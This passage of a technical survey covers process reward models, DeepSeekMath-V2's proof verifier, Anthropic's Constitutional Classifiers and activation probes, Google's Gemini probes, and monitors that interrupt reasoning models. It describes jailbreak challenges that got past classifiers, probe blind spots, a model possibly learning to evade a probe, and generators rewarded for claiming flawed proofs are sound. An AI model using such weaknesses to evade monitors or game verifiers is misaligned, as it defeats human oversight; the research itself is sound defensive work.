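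Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set. On hard problems, a correct final answer from these models was therefore poor evidence of sound reasoning. Open models from 2024 wrote the solutions, and newer ones probably make fewer such errors.

A checker's score on *ProcessBench* combines the share *e* of faulty solutions in which it locates the first error with the share *c* of correct solutions that it accepts:

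F1 = 2*ec*/(*e* + *c*).

A checker that rejects everything has a *c* of zero and scores zero. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used this test to compare three sources of labels for checkers built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. One source was a larger language model asked to judge each step.

| Labels | Training solutions | Right answer when choosing one of eight | F1, all sets | Omni-MATH: first error found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted |
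|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| From a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The checkers' ranking reverses between the third column and the fourth. The checker with automatic labels was the best at choosing answers but the worst at finding errors, even though it had more than three times as much data as the checker with human labels. On the hardest problems, it failed to locate 88% of the errors and rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. All three checkers were slightly worse at choosing answers than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%.

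A test that counts only final answers favours lenient checkers, because a strict one may lose a point for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested checkers on such solutions. The published *Math-Shepherd* checker caught about 14% of the faulty steps, and the checker trained on human labels caught 38%. Several public checkers also gave their lowest score to the last step, which states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Optimising these checkers for choosing answers had turned them partly into outcome checkers, although their developers had meant them to check the process.

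The continuation method estimates whether a solution is likely to reach the correct answer, but a process reward model should measure whether the current step is correct. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only when the continuations and the judging model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a checker trained on it found errors as well as one trained on the full set with the judging model's labels. With more data prepared this way, their seven-billion-parameter checker reached an F1 of 73.5 and a larger one reached 78.3.

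*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still describes locating the first error as difficult. To address this, it builds faulty solutions with the help of a symbolic prover, a program that follows exact logical rules, so that the developer knows where each error is. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a checker that learned from automatic pseudo-labels again scored very low, and the strongest checker was the larger team's model with extensive step supervision.

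### Checkers that write out their reasoning

The checkers described so far read a solution once and put a number on each step. A language model can instead write a critique, in which it repeats a calculation or tries a counterexample before it decides. Zhang and colleagues gave several general models the *ProcessBench* solutions and asked them to do this:

| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 87.9 |
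| Zhang and colleagues' largest process reward model | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B, asked for a critique | 45.5 |

Writing a critique did not help much by itself, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B did worse than a small checker trained on human labels. QwQ and o1-mini, which had learned to reason at length, did much better, but QwQ rejected 32% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 8% for o1-mini. The models differ in size and training, so the table cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

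A person or a second model can also check whether the objection in a written critique is real, which they can't do with a bare score of 0.2. Critiques take longer to produce, and the judge that Sinha and colleagues used for drones was similarly slow, but a delay does little harm when the thing being supervised is a written proof.

Developers can train such a checker without any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards the checker only for predicting whether the final answer is right. The argument is that training will favour careful examination of the steps because it leads to more accurate predictions. This works where faulty steps lead to wrong answers. On problems like those in Omni-MATH, where about half of the right answers came from solutions with a faulty step, the reward would often punish a checker for finding a real error.

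### DeepSeekMath-V2

Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a proof verifier and then used it to train a proof generator. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and scores the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic is sound but it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw.

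The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the reward is

*R* = *R*_format × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|),

where *R*_format is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it assumes what it is supposed to prove. A verifier that misses this flaw but gives 0 because it objects to a correct calculation still receives the full reward. A generator that relied on the criticism would rewrite the wrong part of the proof.

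Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier. Mathematicians graded some of the verifier's critiques on whether the faults were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to imitate these grades. Its grade, *R*_meta, became a third factor in the verifier's reward, so the invented objection in the example now gets no reward. The average grade for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. However, the meta-verifier gave these grades, and its grades were also part of the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

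The meta-verifier mainly protects against false alarms. If the verifier overlooks a fault and its critique lists none, the meta-verifier has no objection to examine.

#### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The verifier's score then became the reward for the generator. At first, when the team asked the generator to judge its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore made the generator follow each proof with an assessment of it, in the same form as the verifier's critiques, and rewarded both parts. If the verifier gives the proof *s* and the generator gives itself *s*′, the reward for a response in the right form is

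0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *R*_meta.

With full marks for the quality of the assessment, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that has failed to prove the theorem earns more reward by reporting the failure than by claiming success, and more still by repairing the proof first. If the verifier could give either 0 or 1, the generator's best choice is to report the more likely score, and this choice doesn't change the reward for the proof itself.

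However, the reward depends on the verifier's assessment, so a proof with a flaw that the verifier misses earns the full 1.00 if the generator confidently claims that the proof is complete. Training therefore makes the generator honest only about the faults that the verifier can find.

#### New training data from harder proofs

As the generator improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier needs new examples. Experts could score each new proof, but this becomes slow as the problems get harder. Shao and colleagues automated the scoring by running the verifier many times:

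1. The verifier writes *n* separate critiques of the proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives *m* opinions, and the critique counts as valid if most of them support it.
3. If at least *k* of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score. If no critique contains a valid fault, the proof receives 1. Otherwise the team discards it or sends it to an expert.

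Repeating the critique helps when the verifier sometimes detects a flaw. If one critique catches it 20% of the time, and the critiques are independent, at least one of sixteen will catch it 97% of the time. The next verifier can then learn from the automatic label to catch the flaw in a single attempt. But if the verifier never detects the flaw, all the critiques approve the proof however many there are, the proof receives a label of 1, and the next verifier learns from a wrong label.

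In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgments but give no rate of agreement. The most important figure is how often experts found a serious fault in proofs that the procedure had scored 1.

In each round, the team improved the verifier first, then started the generator from the verifier's weights. From the second round, the new verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The finished DeepSeekMath-V2 is a single model that does both. This is about as tightly as a developer can couple a supervisor to its system in training, so there is little reason to expect the two to be independent. Sharing weights also has a benefit, because the generator, which has to avoid faults, inherits the verifier's skill at finding them.

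#### Results

For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in all. It then revised the best proofs in response to the critiques, for up to sixteen rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians marked the final proofs:

| Contest | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
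| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two results were good enough for a gold medal. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. These expert marks are much stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier was the judge. But they cover only the highest-scoring proof for each of 24 problems, so they do not measure how often the verifier approves faulty proofs in general.

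### The systems of 2026

NVIDIA adopted the same approach for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) first trained one version on about 415,000 worked examples. More than half were critiques of proofs, and another 52,000 were reviews of critiques or self-assessments. They trained a second version by reinforcement learning with DeepSeek's reward, but set the weight for self-assessment to zero, so only the proof's score counted. They used both versions together with the original model.

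During the search, the two trained versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all sixteen judgments gave full marks. It scored 30 of 42 points at IMO 2026, one above the gold medal cutoff. A generator can evidently do well without DeepSeek's reward for honest self-assessment when separate judges check its work, though it is unclear from this result whether the reward would have helped.

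The official marking also showed that the checkers had missed some errors. The system's own verifiers scored it at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that the researchers consulted afterwards. Moshkov and colleagues trace the whole gap from the official score to Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave credit for proofs that earned one point each from the human markers. They call this a shared blind spot. Because the models can make the same mistakes, sixteen unanimous judgments are much weaker evidence than sixteen independent ones would be.

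More varied models helped with generation. In the team's experiments, a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the first version's attempts added little. Two other systems from 2026 extend this work. Aletheia, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, applies a generator, a verifier and a reviser to research-level mathematics. Nemotron-Cascade 2, a compact model, writes proofs nearly as well as the best open models.

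### Three uses for a checker

A developer can use the same checker to rank finished solutions, to steer the generator while it writes, or to reward it in training.

Ranking solutions is the simplest use of a checker, because a bad choice affects only one problem and leaves the generator unchanged. But the checker can only choose from what the generator has written. When Zhang and colleagues generated eight solutions per problem, at least one was right for 74.7% of problems. Voting found the right answer for 66.2% and their best checker for 69.3%, so the checker captured a little over a third of the possible gain over voting.

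Generating more candidate solutions improves accuracy only if the checker is good enough. With a seven-billion-parameter *Math-Shepherd* checker, accuracy fell as the number of solutions grew towards 256, but with a seventy-billion-parameter one it rose. A larger pool contains more right answers, but also more wrong ones that the checker wrongly scores highly, and the checker picks the solution with the highest score. Using a small checker to choose among a large generator's solutions gave worse results than taking a vote among the solutions.

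In steering, which *R-PRM* (2025) lists as guided search, the checker acts before the solution is complete. The generator proposes several next steps, and the software keeps the one the checker rates highest and continues from there. With four options at each of ten steps, the generator writes 40 steps, as many as in four complete solutions, but the search can in principle reach over a million different paths. However, the checker may discard the right path early. If it has a 5% chance of doing so at each step, the right path survives all ten steps only about 60% of the time. Keeping several partial solutions reduces that risk but takes more computation.

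Automatic labels may be better for steering than for finding errors. Steering involves choosing the step most likely to lead to the answer and continuing from there, and the continuation method estimates that likelihood. DeepSeek and NVIDIA steer at a coarser level by having the generator revise whole proofs in response to critiques. Stopping a model in the middle of an answer requires faster checks than these.

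Rewarding the generator changes the system itself. The *Math-Shepherd* team trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, with rewards from each kind of checker, then let it give one answer per problem:

| Training | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward for the whole solution | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Reward for each step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

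The trained generator keeps this gain without a checker, so using the model takes no extra time. Before the training, choosing answers with the step checker beat a vote on competition problems by 37.3% to 35.1%, but afterwards it lost by 41.1% to 42.3%. According to the team, the original checker was too weak for the improved generator. DeepSeek addresses this problem by repeatedly retraining the verifier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that rewards also encourage the generator to produce whatever the checker wrongly rates highly.

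### What depends on having a checkable answer

Automatic labels depend completely on known answers, since a continuation counts as a success only if it matches one. The method that rewards a checker for predicting outcomes also depends on them completely. Human step labels depend on them less, but Lightman and colleagues used known answers to select convincing solutions that were wrong, to help the labellers and to mark the final test. They say that nobody knows how far their result extends beyond mathematics. Their results on physics and chemistry exam questions extend it a little, though those questions also have definite answers.

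DeepSeekMath-V2 does not need a known answer to compare against, so its method is the most likely to carry over to other subjects. But it relies on mathematicians usually being able to agree on whether a proof is valid, which gives the verifier reliable scores to learn from. It also relies on the proof containing everything the verifier needs, so that a second model can confirm a fault by reading the same text.

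A stricter check is possible when a generator writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, because a program can then verify every step. As with the lidar certificates of Jackson and colleagues, the untrusted system does the hard work and a simple checker verifies the result. The checker cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise a checker for proofs in ordinary language.

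Work outside mathematics has fewer of these advantages. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. For example, a programming agent's command to delete a folder can be technically valid but still wrong because the user wanted to keep the files. A checker can't learn that from the command alone, and developers can run the continuation eight times to see how it ends only in a copy of the system where deleting the folder does no harm.

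## Classifiers that read a language model's output and activations as it writes

A chat model usually sends its answer to the user as it writes, so a supervisor that waits for the end, as a proof checker can, will judge only text that the user has already read. To prevent harm, the supervisor has to recognise a dangerous answer from its opening and stop the rest.

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but some users find jailbreaks, prompts that get around this training. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because a person without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions to make a weapon.

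*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads Claude's answer as it appears. Either can block the exchange.

### From written rules to training examples

The team did not collect real conversations about weapons. It started from a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution, that names restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes buying, purifying and mass-producing controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

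1. A language model without refusal training writes questions for every category on both lists, and answers to them.
2. A second model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless text.

Each generated example takes its label from the rule used to generate it, so nobody has to label it by hand. Developers can respond to a new danger by adding a rule and generating more data. However, the labels are reliable only if the generated text fits the rule. When the team tried adding examples from an automated attack generator that were meant to be harmless, many were so close to the restricted categories that they confused the classifier, and the team left them out of the improved version.

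A classifier trained on too few harmless examples may learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious. A homework question about acids might then score almost as high as a dangerous request. Developers usually set the threshold so that the classifier rejects at most a small share of harmless requests, so they would have to raise it above the homework question's score, and the classifier would then miss some dangerous requests. Detection improved by more than 40% when Sharma and colleagues included data from the permitted list instead of using only the general pool of harmless text. Harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry all helped.

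Borderline cases are still difficult to classify. The chemical-weapons classifiers rejected 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a graduate-level test. A classifier can therefore have a low false alarm rate across all users but a much higher one for working chemists.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The answer classifier is a language model with an extra output. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the answer.

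The training examples have one label for the whole answer, *y*, which is 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Let *p*_t be the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens and *ℓ* the penalty for a wrong estimate. Training reduces

*L* = *ℓ*(*y*, *p*_1) + *ℓ*(*y*, *p*_2) + … + *ℓ*(*y*, *p*_T),

along with a term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text. The classifier thus learns to predict the final verdict from every partial answer.

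Once the software has stopped an answer, a later, lower score makes no difference. If the scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the user never receives the third token. During training, the team therefore gradually replaced each score with the highest score so far. Using the highest score from the start would have made training unstable, because only one token in each answer would have affected the classifier's adjustments.

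The model was also somewhat less accurate when it scored every token than when it gave a single verdict in words. The team accepted this because users expect to see answers as Claude writes them.

A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. But when Sharma and colleagues cut off the blocked answers where the software would have stopped them, 117 already contained harmful information, so up to 4.5% of the attempts may have succeeded, rather than 3.3%. The software also has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. In an earlier trial, a bug let through as many as 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after an answer was flagged. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until the team discovered the bug.

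### Tests of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. A language model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and counted it if it had at least half as much detail. No jailbreak worked on all ten questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

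The improved version had smaller classifiers and a much longer list of permitted content. On automated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best detection on their jailbreak data, within limits on false alarms, so the true success rate may be somewhat higher than 4.4%.

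People then did better than the automated attacks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a week-long public challenge in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack because participants could have the answers graded automatically and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Even so, a fixed list of prompts is a weaker test than a person who can keep adjusting an attack.

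### Judging the question and answer together

Some of the jailbreaks that beat the first version produced answers that looked harmless without the question. "Mix them slowly and keep the bowl cool" could be advice about mayonnaise or something dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which rereads the growing answer together with the question.

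This gave the supervisor the missing context but increased the computation it needed by 50%, because a larger model now had to read the answers. The team reduced the computation by checking exchanges in two stages, as Claude Code's classifier does. A classifier that needs little computation reads every exchange and passes doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse.

If the first check costs *c*_1 per exchange, the second costs *c*_2, and the first passes on a share *p* of exchanges, the average cost is

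*C* = *c*_1 + *p* × *c*_2.

In the team's first two-stage system, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*_2 = 1,

*C* = 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

so the two stages cost less than half as much as running the strong classifier on everything. The first check accounts for 77% of that cost. Even if it passed on only 5% of exchanges, the total would fall only to 0.38, so the team needed a much cheaper first check.

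The first check also limits what the whole system can catch, because the strong classifier reads only the exchanges that the first check flags. If the first check flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. Developers can reduce misses at the first stage by setting its threshold low, since a false alarm there only uses some extra computation.

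### Probes

The new first check is a probe, a small classifier that reads Claude's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while processing each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*_t = *w* · *h*_t + *b*,

where *h*_t is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A higher score means that the exchange is more likely to be harmful.

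Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

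The team made two changes to the usual training. First, it averaged the scores of 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 16 by accident and the other fifteen score −4, the average is −2.75, which does not trigger an alarm.

The second change deals with labels that cover a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful, because it appears once under each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the penalty at each token in proportion to e^*z̄*, where *z̄* is the averaged score. A token scoring 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one scoring −4. The probe can therefore score the opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. A high score in a harmless answer still receives a large penalty.

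On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier also ranked the attacks less similarly than the two separate classifiers did, which suggests the probe picks up something that classifiers reading only text miss.

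The final system runs the probe on all traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and the decision then combined both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Since *c*_1 is now close to zero, *C* is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43. The team reports the same eightfold reduction.

### How much better is the second version?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Paid participants again attacked each one, trying to get answers to eight questions. A jailbreak counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

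| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

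The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed, compared with 23.7% for the first version. Comparing those two figures exaggerates the improvement, because the 1% was measured on traffic to Claude Opus 4, which takes more computing to run than the model in the earlier test, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. The table compares the classifiers on the same basis and still shows a reduction of more than 96%.

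On a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for a rebuilt version of the older design to 0.05% for the new system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38%. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on the scores. Some of the requests counted in it may have deserved refusal, so the false alarm rate could be lower.

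The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be more than one in ten. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. This is better evidence for judging question and answer together than for any one of the later changes. The guarded models also differed between tests, and the team changed some of the questions and prizes during testing.

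No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Participants in the paid test of the two-stage design without a probe also found none, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Google's probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

Google has also put probes into its public Gemini service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the research behind them, which used probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read only the user's input. The researchers deliberately tested them on inputs unlike the training data, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier. These are the shares of harmful inputs that each missed:

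| Harmful input | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New jailbreaks written by a language model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly all the long attacks because it averages its score over the whole input. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt that long, a 30-token harmful request makes up one part in 30,000 of the average, so even a very high score on those tokens has almost no effect.

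Using the highest single score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms, since every extra token could score high by accident. If that happens once in a million tokens, a 100-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. The probe Google selected instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It rejected 1.2% of harmless long prompts.

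The selected probe achieved this after training only on short inputs. Training another kind of probe on long inputs cut its miss rate on them from 88% to 1.3%, but raised the training cost 22-fold because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

A better design helped much less with the new jailbreaks. The selected probe missed more than two in five of them, partly because Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. The thresholds don't explain all the misses, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many while also rejecting fewer ordinary requests. Flash can use its general knowledge, whereas a probe has only the pattern it learned from its examples.

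The researchers therefore combined the two. Their probe decides clear cases, and Flash judges the rest. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either one alone, although the uncertainty was large. This probe can reject a request by itself, whereas the one in Anthropic's system can only accept an exchange or pass it on. That saves computation, but when the probe raises a confident false alarm, no second check can correct it.

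### When the model changes

A probe's weights work only for the model whose activations it was trained on, because a new model represents the same ideas with different patterns of numbers. Anthropic used one probe on Claude Sonnet 4 for its experiments and another on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system. A classifier that reads text can monitor a new model without retraining, although its miss rate may change if the new model writes differently.

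Developers can retrain the probe with little effort by running the labelled exchanges they kept through the new model and fitting new weights. Cunningham and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their data for this. Retesting takes much more work, because the 1,700 hours of attacks tested one probe with one model and one classifier.

If developers update the model but keep the old probe, it will still produce scores, but they may be less accurate. If the probe then sent only half of the harmful exchanges to the second classifier, the system would miss at least half of them, however good that classifier was. Replaying stored jailbreaks through the updated model before release would reveal this. Developers could also send the second classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe accepts, which would raise the compute used only from about 0.055 to 0.065. This is a weaker check than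 the replay because harmful exchanges are rare, so the sample would contain few of them.

The probe gives the supervisor information that the text may not show. To answer a disguised request, a model usually has to work out what the user wants, and its activations may reveal this. Anthropic also argues that activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than text. The attack tests give this some support, but participants attacked the probe and classifier together, so the results do not show how hard the probe alone is to fool. A model could also learn to evade a probe if developers trained the model against the probe's score.

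The probe also shares some of Claude's blind spots. If Claude does not recognise that instructions are dangerous, it may fail to refuse, and its activations may contain nothing for the probe to detect. The probe's partial independence from the text classifiers does not prevent this, because the probe still relies on what Claude recognises. The text classifier might recognise the danger, but in Anthropic's design it reads the exchange only if the probe passes it on.

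A probe is a good first check for a company that runs its own model, if the company retrains the probe with each model release and uses a text classifier as a second check. Outside auditors and business customers usually receive only the text, so they have to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the developer's own figures.

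## Supervisors that interrupt a language model or agent while it works

Anthropic's classifiers stop dangerous answers, and the user loses a few paragraphs at most. Stopping an agent after hours of work loses much more, and many of the agent's errors are unintentional ones that a supervisor could correct. Several recent designs therefore let a supervisor interrupt with a hint, a correction or a replacement action, after which the model continues. The designs differ in when the supervisor checks the work and how much it can intervene.

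### A fast model that watches a slow one

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this working often shows that something has gone wrong. A model may repeatedly confirm the same answer, or identify that a question lacks a necessary number and then invent one. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, faster model to watch for such signs. The fast model, Jev, reads a passage and a statement about it, and returns the probability *p* that the statement is true instead of writing text.

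The reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens, at the end of a line. Jev might then judge the statement that the model has reached an answer and keeps rechecking it without naming a specific doubt. A process reward model would have to decide whether the reasoning is correct, but Jev only has to recognise a habit that is visible in the text. The software adds up Jev's judgments in a running score:

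*S* ← max(0, *S* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

A probability above one half raises the score and a lower one reduces it. When the score first rises above zero, the software inserts a reminder into the reasoning that the model may be repeating itself, then resets the score. The model can decide what to do next. If the habit continues and the score reaches a threshold *h*, the software ends the reasoning and makes the model give its final answer or, if the question lacks information, decline to answer.

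This requires no training; Qian and colleagues only choose the threshold *h*, using 200 practice questions for each habit. For each candidate threshold, they count the questions that the model handles correctly alone but wrongly under supervision. They pick the threshold with the fewest such cases, or the lowest one if several tie. For Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, this gave 0.25 for needless checking and 4 for unanswerable questions. After a reminder, one judgment of 0.57 passes 0.25, while passing 4 takes three judgments of 0.8. The higher threshold makes sense for unanswerable questions because a mistaken takeover turns a solvable question into a refusal.

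| Measure | Qwen3-8B alone | Qwen3-8B with SOMA | R1-Distill-Llama-8B alone | R1-Distill-Llama-8B with SOMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 4,232 | 36% fewer | 3,386 | 16% fewer |
| Accuracy on those questions | 91.0% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 70.5% | 87.2% | 38.2% | 59.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 2.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% | 4.8% |

False alarms, shown in the last row, more than doubled for both models. Most of the benefit came from the takeovers. On a subset of the unanswerable questions, reminders alone only raised the share that Qwen3-8B declined from 72% to 74%, compared with 92% when the software could also take over. Jev looks for cases in which the model has already identified the missing information but continued anyway, so a reminder to check again adds little.

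Qian and colleagues tested only two small models and one fast model, and did not measure the delay. Suppose each check takes half a second and the reasoning model writes 100 tokens a second. On an average question, Qwen3-8B would save about 15 seconds of writing and spend about 5 on checks. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both figures would be about 5 seconds, so the user would wait about as long as before.

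### Teaching the supervised model to signal

Jev has to infer from the text what the reasoning model is doing. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026) instead trains the reasoning model to signal this with markers. The model writes one marker before stating its current best answer, another before it continues reasoning, and a third before it stops. A monitor can wait for a marker instead of reading everything, and it can also insert a marker into the text to make the model stop or continue.

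To create the training examples, Cui and colleagues cut recorded reasoning at every step and made the model answer immediately. They put these answers back into the reasoning, behind markers, only where the answer had changed, and then trained the model to imitate the result. After training, Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition rose from 62.5% to 69.2%.

The markers were less reliable as controls. When the researchers forced a stop marker into the mathematics reasoning, Qwen3-8B always stopped. When they forced a continue marker, it continued in only 31% of cases and never changed its answer. In a text game about cooking, the stop marker worked 55% of the time. Cui and colleagues describe the markers as strong learned tendencies, not guarantees, so a supervisor that must be certain of stopping the model needs another way to do it.

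They trained the monitor separately, with reinforcement learning on recordings of the finished reasoning model. At each answer marker, the monitor decided whether more reasoning was worthwhile. When they had it decide after every reasoning step, training collapsed. The answer had not changed in most steps, so the extra decisions added noise and gave the monitor very little to learn from.

The monitor for mathematics also did better with less information. When it received the full reasoning, it learned to stop the model just before the model would have stopped anyway. When it received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, it learned which patterns were unproductive and reduced wasted reasoning by up to half.

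In the safety test, an agent had to collect objects on a grid while avoiding hazards such as lava, and it failed if it committed too many violations. A language model trained to recognise unsafe moves never became reliable enough to use, so Cui and colleagues replaced it with rules derived from the results of earlier moves. These rules were almost always right. If the agent settled on an unsafe move, the monitor substituted the latest safe move the agent had considered, or made it stay still if there was none. The agent had considered a safe move in more than 80% of these cases, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

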